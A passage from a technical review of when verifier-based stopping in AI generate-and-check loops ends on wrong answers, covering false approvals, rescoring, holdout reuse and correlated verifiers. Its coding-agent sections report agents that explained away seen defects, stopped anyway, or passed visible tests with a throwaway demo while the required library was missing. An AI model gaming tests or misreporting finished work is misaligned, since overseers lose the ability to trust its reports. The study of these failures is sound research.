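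VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points, but its 2.2-point lead over not repairing at all was within the margin of error (95% interval −0.4 to +4.8). It also beat a version of the same rule that used the true error rates, which scored 69.4%, probably because VRR-Stop underestimated how often the verifier approved wrong answers. This error gave approvals too much weight and made the rule stop sooner, which happened to help because most repairs did harm.

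The altered problems mainly show damage from rewriting. In one example, the original answer of $75 was correct but got only four of the eight votes. In the repairer's copy of the problem, a charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which got six votes. The repairer had competently solved the altered problem, rather than learned which answers the verifier tends to approve.

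In 55% of the 500 problems, a repair made a correct answer incorrect at some point. Of these damaging repairs, 24% won a majority of the verifier's votes. This is not clear evidence of fitting to the verifier, because each vote approved 36% of incorrect answers in general. The other 76% did not win a majority, so a system that always returned the last version would have returned answers that the verifier rejected.

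### Keeping the earlier answer

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose votes contained almost no information because it approved 39% of correct answers and 36% of incorrect ones. On altered problems, accuracy fell from 80.3% without repair to 22.3% with VRR-Stop.

The rule failed because of how it estimates the verifier's error rates. It looks for two groups of answers, one with many approvals and one with few, and treats them as the correct and incorrect ones. This needs no labels, but it cannot work if correct and incorrect answers get about the same number of approvals. The method estimated that Llama rejected 7.7% of correct answers, when the true figure was 61%. The rule therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of a mistake and kept sending correct answers for repair. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 examples to 7.7% with 300.

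For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, a fallback that keeps the earlier answer unless a new version gets at least five more of the eight votes. It requires no error-rate estimates. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered problems | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
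| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problems | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problems | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The margin of five votes protects against the winner's curse. With Llama, returning the version with the most votes, with no margin, did 45 points worse than VRR-Guard, because the verifier's errors gave some spoiled answers a few extra votes. The margin also blocks some real improvements, so the fallback gained only about half as much as five repairs on the unaltered problems.

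With Qwen2.5-3B too, VRR-Guard did slightly better than VRR-Stop on the altered problems, but it runs all five rounds of repair and voting, while VRR-Stop averaged less than one repair. Wu and colleagues tested the two methods separately and chose between them using labelled examples that showed whether the verifier could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A system that switched between them automatically would need a similar check, repeated after any change of model or task.

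## What have confident wrong stops looked like in practice?

Wu and colleagues altered the problems, but searches also end on wrong answers on unaltered ones. Researchers have found such cases by applying a better check to outputs that a verifier had approved.

### Drawings that scored 100 out of 100

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studies edits to drawings in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code. The generator receives the code for a drawing and an instruction, such as to remove a shark's teeth, and must work out which lines to change. This is hard because the code gives few clues to what it depicts. From the code for one shark, GPT-4 guessed an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 guessed a seagull.

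After each edit, a verifier model scores the result from 0 to 100 and comments on it. The loop stops at the first score of 100. If the score is lower, the generator uses the comments to revise the code, for up to five rounds. Reux and colleagues ran 100 tasks three times with each pairing of generator and verifier, using Gemini 3 Flash and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. Eight people then rated the drawings from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the edit followed the instruction perfectly.

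A score of 100 always ends the loop, so the share of these drawings that people rated below 5 is the share of wrong stops. The table shows this share for verifiers that saw the code, the image or both.

| Verifier and generator | Code only | Code and image | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini checking Gemini | 32% | 29%* | 24% |
| Gemini checking Qwen | 47% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen checking Qwen | 70% | 72% | 68% |

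*For scores of 98 or more.

A score of 100 is the highest confidence these verifiers can report, so raising the threshold could not have prevented the wrong stops. The verifiers gave high scores to most drawings, good or bad.

The base rate also matters. Gemini started with around 75 correct drawings out of 100, and Qwen with 20 to 24. A perfect score from Gemini was therefore good evidence that a Qwen drawing was correct, but Gemini's own accepted drawings were correct about as often as its first attempts. Reux and colleagues also found that Gemini's scores tracked human ratings much more closely on Qwen's drawings than on its own.

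To test how much a better stopping decision could help, one experiment used a verifier that only measured how closely a drawing resembled drawings people had already rated perfect. With this verifier, Gemini reached up to 85 correct drawings, while the best ordinary verifier added only 2 to its starting number. This suggests that false approvals had been ending Gemini's searches too early. Qwen gained only 2 from the same verifier, but as many as 17 from one that gave it comments. The similarity check is impractical as a remedy because it needs examples of the correct drawing.

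The human standard was strict because a rating of 4, "mostly applied", counted as wrong. Someone who would accept a nearly perfect edit would find fewer wrong stops than the table shows.

### Proofs that passed the model's own verifier

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia generates a solution, verifies it and revises it, according to the news article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Its verifier reads proofs written in ordinary language and does not need a formal version.

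The verifier passed solutions to 212 of the problems. Mathematicians then graded all 212.

| Mathematicians' verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

Of the 200 solutions with a clear grade, 68.5% were flawed. If a solution also has to address the intended problem, 93.5% were wrong.

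Most of the verifier's approvals were wrong because valid solutions were so rare, not because it passed nearly everything. Excluding the ambiguous cases and the 63 valid solutions, 625 problems remain, and the verifier passed a flawed solution to 137 of them (22%). It was still useful as a filter for human experts, since it cut the number of solutions to read by more than two thirds, but it would have been a very poor rule for when to stop and publish.

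The 50 valid but unintended solutions are a different kind of wrong stop. Some problem statements had errors or omissions that made them too easy. More often, a term had several possible meanings, and Aletheia had no information about which one the database used. A formal proof checker would have rejected flawed proofs but not these, because each one proves the statement as Aletheia interpreted it.

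Even the mathematicians' grading was fallible. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to reduce the number of solutions the experts had to check. Four of five mathematicians accepted a step in one solution as standard, but the fifth considered it too loose, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement. Nine of the 13 correct solutions were already in the literature.

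### Coding agents that stop when their tests pass

Coding agents run tests as they edit software, so a passing test is a natural place to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this rule on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored the code at each step with the benchmark's hidden tests. From these records, they could work out what an agent would have submitted if it had stopped at its first passing test. They counted any run of the repository's tests that reported passes and no failures as a "passing test", whether or not those tests covered the bug.

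With mini-SWE-agent, the simpler of two programs the agents used to run commands, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with code that failed the hidden tests. Only 2% to 6% went on to produce code that passed. After its first passing test, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, typically ran another 18 commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. 80% to 87% of the time, it then submitted the code it already had.

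A wrong stop is therefore not always a premature one. Yang and colleagues break down the loss in success rate from stopping early into three factors:

loss = share of runs that the rule stops × share of those in which the agent would have changed its code later × net share of those changes that would have repaired it

By this measure, stopping early loses nothing if the agent would never have fixed the code, although the submission is still wrong. For Qwen3.6-27B, the loss was 0.3 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent. This was mainly because the model changed its code after the stopping point in 10% of stopped runs in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

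Yang and colleagues also tried stopping only after the same code had passed twice. This cut the cost by 23% in new runs and lowered the success rate by 1 point, though they could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. If the second pass comes from the same tests as the first, it shows that the agent has stopped editing but adds little evidence that the code is correct.

Newer and stronger agents have the same problem on longer tasks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents added features to existing software in stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code. They could run their own tests but did not see the results of the hidden tests. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last self-test passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

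These figures imply that agents finished on a passing self-test in about 77% of correct stages (the true-accept rate) and 70% of incorrect ones (the false-accept rate), a ratio of 1.1. A passing self-test was therefore almost no help in judging whether a stage was correct.

One reason is that the self-tests rarely covered earlier stages. Of the later stages that failed, 73% had inherited a defect from earlier code. After a failed stage, the agent missed the error during the next stage 95% of the time. An agent could write reasonable tests for each new request and still build on already broken code.

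Visible tests can also leave gaps, as the original HumanEval and MBPP tests did. In an example from *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote software to lay out web pages. The software passed every public test but gave floats (elements, such as pictures, that text flows around) the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden ones.

*Multi-step SWE* also examines how agents described their work when they stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of the steps it failed and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Few failures happened because the agent ran out of time. In many failures, the agent had seen evidence of the defect but explained it away or stopped anyway.

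Giving the agent access to the hidden tests may not solve the problem. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent could use the tests as it worked. It passed them with a throwaway demo, while the library it was supposed to build was unused or missing.

### Medical image questions and repeated approval

In *Verification Mirage*, six small open models each answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. The datasets' reference answers served as the better check.

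On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their right ones, so an approval raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only about 1.15. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were also 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was the model's own, after controls for general leniency and for how convincing the mistakes were.

Some verifiers accepted almost any plausible answer. In one test, the researchers showed Phi-4-Multimodal two different answers to the same question, one at a time. It accepted both answers in 187 of 255 pairs, including 63 of the 68 pairs in which one answer was yes and the other was no.

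In another experiment, the generator received the verifier's verdict and explanation and then answered again, over five turns, even if the verifier had approved its answer. By the fifth turn, the verifier had falsely approved at least one answer for 75.9% to 98.5% of the questions that the model first got wrong, depending on the model.

This range covers only questions that the model first answered incorrectly, and it counts a question after a single false approval, whatever happens later. It is therefore different from the share of final answers that were wrong. A larger run covered 6,000 sequences of answers from all five datasets. Among the sequences that began with a wrong answer, 87.7% received a false approval at some point. Over all sequences, 61.4% of final answers were wrong, compared with 58.8% of first answers.

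Across the datasets, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

The cumulative figure is a better guide to what would happen if the process stopped at its first approval. Everything before that approval would be the same, so a question that received a false approval would have ended with a wrong answer unless the verifier had already approved a corrected one. Such exceptions must be rare because so few answers were corrected. Most false approvals came early, since the cumulative share grew by only 9 to 15 percentage points over the later turns.

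The researchers then replaced the verifier with MirageCheck, which identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then has a fresh copy of the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. Among questions initially answered wrong, the share with a false approval fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, though each check took about nine model calls. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as before any revision. Better verification had kept the loop from lowering accuracy, but the generator still could not correct most of its mistakes.

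### Fact-checking with a score margin

A search can also require more than one good score before it stops. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a small Llama model to judge claims against retrieved evidence. For each claim, the model repeatedly wrote a justification and labeled the evidence as supporting, refuting or conflicting. A fine-tuned copy of the model scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

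The search stopped when the best score for one label was at least 0.15 higher than the best score for any other. If only one label had appeared, it stopped after five attempts. It made at most 15 attempts and used the label from the highest-scoring one. Prakash compared this rule with always making 15 attempts.

On QuanTemp, a set of 2,495 claims involving numbers and dates, stopping early reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 53.3% and cut computing time by 42%. On ClaimDecomp, which had only 200 claims, accuracy was 42.5% with early stopping and 42.0% without it. More than half of the final labels on ClaimDecomp were wrong under either rule, so early stopping can't explain most of those errors.

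A breakdown of the QuanTemp results gives a better idea of which errors came from stopping early. It uses macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the three labels equally.

| Attempts before stopping | Claims | Early stopping | Always 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1,299 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| 6–10 | 67 | 40.0 | 37.4 |
| 11–15 | 1,129 | 47.6 | 49.3 |

The gap was largest on the claims where the search stopped soonest. The claims that stopped within five attempts were no easier by this measure, even with all 15 attempts, although Prakash expected easy claims to end early. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because the two methods used separate random samples. The results also differ by 1.8 points on the claims that used 11 to 15 attempts, where stopping early can't have had much effect. On ClaimDecomp, the two methods performed almost equally on the claims that stopped within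 five attempts.

One of the thesis's examples shows that a confident stop can have weak support even when the label is correct. The claim was that LeBron James had tweeted criticism of a police officer who shot a teenager. The search stopped after three attempts with a score of 0.998 for "supports", 0.755 above the next label. The two evidence passages describe the shooting, but neither mentions James or a tweet. The verifier could not have detected this because it received only the claim, the label and the justification, not the evidence.

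Requiring a margin can also keep a search from ending. When Prakash removed the limit of 15 attempts, one claim went through 1,827 scored attempts, and the best two labels were still 0.0003 apart.

### How the cases compare

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they do not rank the verifiers from best to worst.

| Case | What ended the search | Share wrong | Share of what |
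|---|---|---|---|
| TikZ drawings | first score of 100 | 24–72% | accepted drawings |
| Erdős problems | verifier's approval | 68.5% | accepted solutions with a clear grade |
| Bug fixes | first passing self-test, in replay | 25–34% | runs that passed a self-test |
| Software features | agent's decision to finish | 47% | stages whose last self-test passed |
| Medical images | nothing before the fifth turn | 61% | all final answers |
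| Fact-checking (QuanTemp) | score margin or attempt limit | 47% | all claims |

The TikZ study is the clearest example of a confident wrong stop, because the first score above the threshold ended the search, people checked the result, and the score was the highest possible. Its main weakness is that it covered only 100 tasks and two models. The Erdős study used a demanding check on hard problems, but its results cover approvals rather than degrees of confidence. The replayed bug fixes show what a first-pass rule would have submitted, but the agents did not use that rule. In the software-feature study, agents could keep working and testing after a pass, so an agent's last passing test was not necessarily its first.

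The medical study's single verdicts measure the false-accept rate directly, without any search. The fact-checking figure includes claims that reached the attempt limit, so it is an error rate for the whole system. Only the breakdown by number of attempts gives much evidence about early stopping.

In most of these cases, the verifier was the generator itself or a closely related model, or the agent chose its own tests, so shared blind spots are a plausible cause of many wrong stops. The TikZ results only partly support this. Gemini was a much better judge of Qwen's drawings than Qwen was, but Gemini is also the stronger model, and Reux and colleagues did not test Qwen as a judge of Gemini's drawings.

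These cases also don't show how common wrong stops are in ordinary use, because researchers chose hard problems or verifiers they suspected were weak. Wrong stops would be much rarer on easy tasks with reliable tests. The percentages don't separate the effect of selection from that of a low base rate of correct solutions, either. The same share of the Erdős verifier's approvals could have been flawed even if it had judged only one solution per problem.

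## Does rescoring the accepted answer on held-out evidence remove the bias?

Rescoring gives an unbiased estimate of the accepted answer's quality if the errors in the new evidence are independent of the errors that let the answer pass. A second call to the same verifier usually doesn't meet this condition, so it removes only part of the overstatement. Rescoring also doesn't change the answer, so wrong answers are accepted as often as before unless someone rejects outputs because of their new scores.

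### What counts as held out

Evidence is *held out* if it was not used to produce the output or to decide whether to accept it. A hidden test stops being held out once the generator receives its result, even if the stopping rule never used it. But a held-out check can still make the same mistakes as the verifier, so whether rescoring removes the bias depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

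The table ranks the usual options in the normal model with a threshold of 2, where accepted outputs have an average score of 2.64 and an average quality of 1.32. The error correlations are invented.

| New evidence | Correlation with the verifier's errors | Average new score | Overstatement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh call to the same verifier | 0.75 | 2.31 | 25% |
| New tests | 0.50 | 1.98 | 50% |
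| Verifier trained on separate data | 0.30 | 1.72 | 70% |
| Oracle label | no errors | 1.32 | 100% |

The order of the middle two can change. New tests catch mistakes that the old ones missed, but if the same person or model wrote both sets, both may reflect the same misreading of the task. Two separately trained verifiers may both give higher scores to long, confident answers.

Oracle labels are expensive, but a developer who only wants to know the stop precision can label a random sample of accepted outputs. If 69% of accepted outputs are correct, 100 labels are enough to estimate that figure to within about 9 percentage points.

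### Why an independent rescore is unbiased

Let H be the history of the search, meaning every output, every score and the decision to stop. H determines which output the search accepted, and therefore its true quality Q. Write the new score as R = Q + E′, and suppose that the new error E′ averages zero whatever the history was, so that E[E′ | H] = 0. Then

E[R | H] = Q + E[E′ | H] = Q

and averaging over all the histories that end in a stop gives

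E[R − Q | stop] = 0.

The proof works for any threshold and attempt limit. It also covers a generator that adapts to the verifier, because the adaptation is part of H. If outputs are either correct or incorrect and R is an oracle's label of 1 or 0, the average of R is the stop precision.

The result holds on average, so a single new score can still be far off. The condition on E′ also requires the new errors to average zero over the outputs that passed, not just over everything the generator writes.

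### What a fresh call to the same verifier misses

A verifier's error consists of *call noise*, which changes each time the verifier scores the same output, and *persistent error*, which stays the same. *CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly separates random noise from systematic bias, and lists judges' biases about answer length and towards their own outputs as known examples of systematic bias.

Suppose call noise makes up a quarter of the error variance in the normal model. Each component contributes to the average passing score in proportion to its variance:

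| Component | Variance | Contribution to accepted score | Contribution to fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Persistent error | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Call noise | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.64 | 2.31 |

The fresh call draws new noise, which averages zero, but it repeats the persistent error. The original score was 1.32 too high, and rescoring lowers it by 0.33, which removes only a quarter of the overstatement. An average of a hundred fresh calls would vary less, but its expected value would still be 2.31.

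Such a verifier would look reliable because two of its scores for the same output correlate at 0.875, but its scores correlate with true quality at only 0.71.

Call noise varies widely between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls. The study attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but repeated calls cannot separate quality from persistent error, so quality's true share may be lower.

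*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found much less call noise. Nine of its 12 judges reached a common standard of reliability with one call, and the other three needed two. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, the cheaper judges repeated their scores almost exactly. Their errors were specific to each judge, and correcting for a judge's average harshness or leniency removed only part of its shortfall against the study's benchmark. A fresh call to judges like these would reveal almost nothing about the overstatement.

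A fresh call works better when the error comes from the conversation, as it did in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment.

### When a failed rescore restarts the search

Discarding an output whose new score is too low and continuing the search turns the rescore into a second threshold. The scores that pass it are selected for being high, just like the scores that passed the first one.

Suppose the new check's errors have a variance of 1 and are independent of the first check's, and the search now ends only when both scores are at least 2. In the normal model, 29% of the outputs that pass the first check also pass the second. Their second scores average 2.80 and their true quality averages 1.86, so the rescore is 0.93 too high on average, whereas it was unbiased when it didn't affect when the search stopped.

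Suppose the second gate is a fresh call to the same verifier, and call noise is again a quarter of the error variance. Then 63% of outputs pass again, but their quality averages only 1.49, while their second score averages 2.80. The overstatement is 1.31, almost the same as with one gate.

The second gate improved the outputs in both cases but lengthened the search, from an average of 13 draws with one gate to 43 with independent errors and 20 with the same verifier. It also means that an unbiased estimate needs a third piece of evidence that isn't used to accept or reject answers. The same is true if the system returns no answer after a failed rescore instead of continuing to search, because the answers it does return still tend to have lucky second scores.

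### The cost of reusing held-out evidence

Because good held-out evidence is hard to obtain, developers often reuse the same hidden tests or labelled questions many times. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used simulated data to show how this can go wrong. They generated records with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They used half of the records for training and held out the other 10,000.

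A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out halves and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records but about 50% on new ones. The held-out score was too high because each attribute had passed the held-out check partly by luck, and combining 500 of them added up the effects of that luck.

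Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
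4. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure plus noise, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, except with probability β. For a large budget, the number of held-out records needed grows in proportion to

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

If the questions were fixed in advance, the number of records needed would be only the factor before the multiplication sign. The rest of the formula accounts for letting each question depend on earlier answers. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so asking many more requires few extra records. Quadrupling the budget doubles the number of records needed.

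Thresholdout kept the simulated analyst from overfitting, though reported accuracies were off by up to 4 points. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

The method uses held-out data efficiently only if most checks find no problem. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out records. Threshold stopping with a poor verifier would reach this limit quickly, because accepted scores are usually too high and most checks would find a disagreement.

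A check that returns only pass or fail reveals less about the held-out tests. Dwork and colleagues proved that the chance of a lucky pass grows at most in proportion to the number of possible histories of earlier results. If a search ends at the first pass, the only possible history before any check is that all earlier checks failed. The chance of a lucky pass within m checks is therefore at most m times the chance for one check. If a given wrong output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a randomly drawn set of tests, the chance of a lucky pass in 50 rescores with the same set is at most 5%.

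That bound no longer applies if the generator learns which hidden tests it failed, because it can then write its next output to fit them. The bound also doesn't help with mistakes that every test of that kind would miss.

### Rescoring in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested several of these ideas on their own loops, which rewrote instructions for up to 20 rounds and used the same small set of questions to choose rewrites in every round. Each round produced four rewrites, and the basic rule kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. They measured the real effect on 600 other questions that the loop never used.

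For the best-scoring of K rewrites on fresh questions, their formula is

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewrites' measured scores within a round, h² is the share of that variance due to real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 when K is 4. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the real effects and 4 for the noise, then σ is 5, h² is 0.36, and the overstatement is 3.3 points. Requiring a positive measured gain makes the overstatement larger when most rewrites are harmful. This was usually the case after the first round, when only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the model and task.

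Hu and Tang compared the basic rule with three stricter ones in a pre-registered study. The results here are for loops with 16 selection questions.

*Select-then-confirm* chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won when rescored on the other half. Its final held-out accuracy was 1.6 points below the basic rule's, a difference that could be due to chance. The final instructions still scored 10 to 18 points higher on the selection questions than on held-out ones, compared with 13 to 20 for the basic rule. Each half had only eight questions, and the loop reused them across rounds.

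A significance test at the 5% level accepted very few rewrites. On the question-classification task, it ended 7 to 12 points below the basic rule because it also rejected real improvements.

A *Bayes gate* shrank each measured gain towards the average effect of past rewrites and accepted the rewrite only if the result was positive. If the noise is independent, a rewrite passes when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect, s its standard deviation and e the standard deviation of the noise. For example, if the average rewrite loses 5 points, s is 5 and e is 10, a rewrite needs a measured gain of more than 20 points. The gate ended 2.1 points below the basic rule on average. It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run.

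None of the three rules reliably improved the final instructions, but a held-out rescore that wasn't used to make any decisions did correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on an audit set that the loop never used for selection. The table gives the errors in percentage points over 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The true gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
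|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's report after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit with 64 questions removed the bias using about a tenth of the resources the loop normally uses. However, its typical error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average gain, so one audit of this size often cannot show whether a particular loop made progress. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias but was off by as much as 8.5 points for individual combinations of model and task. Shrinkage also cannot detect the luck that accumulates in the current instructions' score when questions are reused, because that luck affects all the rewrites in a round together.

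The problem also affects existing tools. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that optimizes instructions, starting it from its own best earlier result and using 16 validation questions. The reported improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Correcting a leaderboard by resampling

When a score is an average over many tasks, resampling those tasks can estimate the bias without any new ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied this to leaderboards, where the top entry is likely to have had some luck. They rank all the entries on a smaller random sample of the benchmark's tasks and record how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They estimate the bias by averaging this excess over many samples and scaling it down, because smaller samples involve more luck.

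On SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries and 500 tasks, this lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The adjustment is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and measuring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

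The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of entries is fixed. It corrects only for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. If the benchmark's tests accept some wrong code, the method can't correct the resulting error, because the resamples use the same faulty tests. It also can't correct a judge's single score for one output, because there is nothing to resample.

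### Corrections that need no new evidence

Geneticists have a problem much closer to threshold stopping. A genome-wide study estimates the effect of each of about a million genetic variants on a trait and reports those that pass a strict significance threshold. The reported effects tend to be too large. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Zöllner and Pritchard, 2007) proposed an early correction, and *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) gave a simpler one that needs only the estimate and its standard error.

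These *conditional-likelihood* methods ask which true value best explains the score, given that it passed. For a verifier with normal errors of variance 1 and a threshold of 2, the likelihood of a passing score s from an output of quality μ is

φ(s − μ) / (1 − Φ(2 − μ))

The numerator measures how likely the score s is for an output of quality μ, and the denominator is the probability that such an output passes. The estimate is the μ that maximizes this ratio. At that μ, passing scores would average s.

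*Shrinkage* instead uses the distribution of all the scores, including rejected ones. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a way to do this without knowing the distribution of true quality:

average quality at score s = s + v × (slope of log p at s)

Here v is the variance of the errors and p is the density of all scores. In the normal model, v is 1 and the slope is −s/2, so the formula gives s/2, the correct answer. The two methods can disagree badly:

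| Passing score | Shrinkage | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.05 | −7.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.5 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 3.9 |

The conditional-likelihood method treats every quality as equally plausible before the score is seen. When a score is just above the threshold, the estimate falls to −7.8, because terrible outputs rarely pass and those that do tend to score just above the threshold. A score of 4 is so far above the threshold that the method barely corrects it, even though outputs with a quality near 4 are extremely rare. In genetics, the threshold applies to effects in both directions, so the method pulls weak estimates towards zero rather than far below it.

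Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, compared these methods on simulated and real data. For the real data, they randomly split the participants in a large British health study in half, found significant variants in one half and measured those variants' effects in the other. In five of six such tests, at least one version of conditional likelihood was less accurate than no correction. Conditional likelihood tended to correct too much near the threshold.

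Shrinkage and a resampling method did better when there were many significant variants. For height and body mass index, the resampling method cut the average squared error by about 40%. For type 2 diabetes, which had few independent signals, every method made the estimates worse in one of the two tests. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before using shrinkage or resampling. A single search usually produces one passing score, so to use either method a developer would have to pool scores from many problems and assume they are comparable.

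Conditional likelihood doesn't need the pool, but it assumes that the threshold was the only selection and that the errors have a known distribution. Shrinkage with this formula also requires normal errors of known variance. This is reasonable in genetics, where the standard error follows from the sample size. A developer might estimate a verifier's error variance by repeating calls, but this measures only the call noise. In the example where call noise is a quarter of the error variance, v would be 0.25 instead of 1, and shrinkage would lower the average accepted score from 2.64 to 2.31. A fresh call gives the same figure, because both methods correct only for call noise. Measuring the persistent error requires oracle labels for at least some outputs.

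*Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (2009) reports that data selected by rank and significance cannot give an unbiased estimate on their own. A replication study can, and the paper shows how to combine the original data with the replication for a more precise estimate than the replication alone gives. An accepted score can therefore still be useful after an independent rescore. In the normal model, the best estimate from an accepted score S and an independent rescore R is (S + R)/3. Its average squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for R alone, provided the assumed distribution of quality is right.

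## How much does a second verifier add?

A second verifier that must also accept the output can prevent most wrong stops, but only if the two verifiers make different mistakes. Take the running example (π = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.1). If a second verifier has the same rates and errs independently, both accept 0.9² = 81% of correct outputs and 0.1² = 1% of incorrect ones. Stop precision rises from 69% to

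(0.2 × 0.81) / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 95%

and the average search lengthens from 3.8 draws to 5.9. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by T/F, here 9, so the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target error rate.

Now suppose 5% of incorrect outputs fall in a blind spot that all the verifiers share. For the overall false-accept rate to stay at 10%, each verifier must accept 5.3% of the other incorrect outputs. A single check is as good as before, but further checks add much less.

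| Checks that must all accept | Precision, independent errors | Precision, shared blind spot | Expected draws, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 95% | 79% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 5.4 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 75% | 6.3 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 9.1 |

The second check helps because it catches almost all the ordinary mistakes that passed the first. After that, 95% of the incorrect outputs that remain are in the blind spot. A third check rejects 10% of the remaining correct outputs but only 5% of the remaining incorrect ones, so precision falls. This decline depends on the verifiers rejecting correct outputs independently. If they all rejected the same 10%, precision would level off at 82%.

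### Why later checks catch less

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) analyzes verifiers that share mistakes to any degree. In Han's model, each incorrect output has its own *latent false-accept rate* α, the probability that a check accepts it, and F is the average of α over the generator's incorrect outputs. In the blind-spot example, α is 1 for 5% of incorrect outputs and 0.053 for the rest.

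Han assumes that, for a given output, the checks are independent, so an incorrect output passes k of them with probability αᵏ. The share of all incorrect outputs that pass k checks is the average of this quantity, which statisticians call the k-th moment of α:

mₖ = E[αᵏ]

If the checks never reject a correct output, stop precision after k checks is

π / (π + (1 − π)mₖ)

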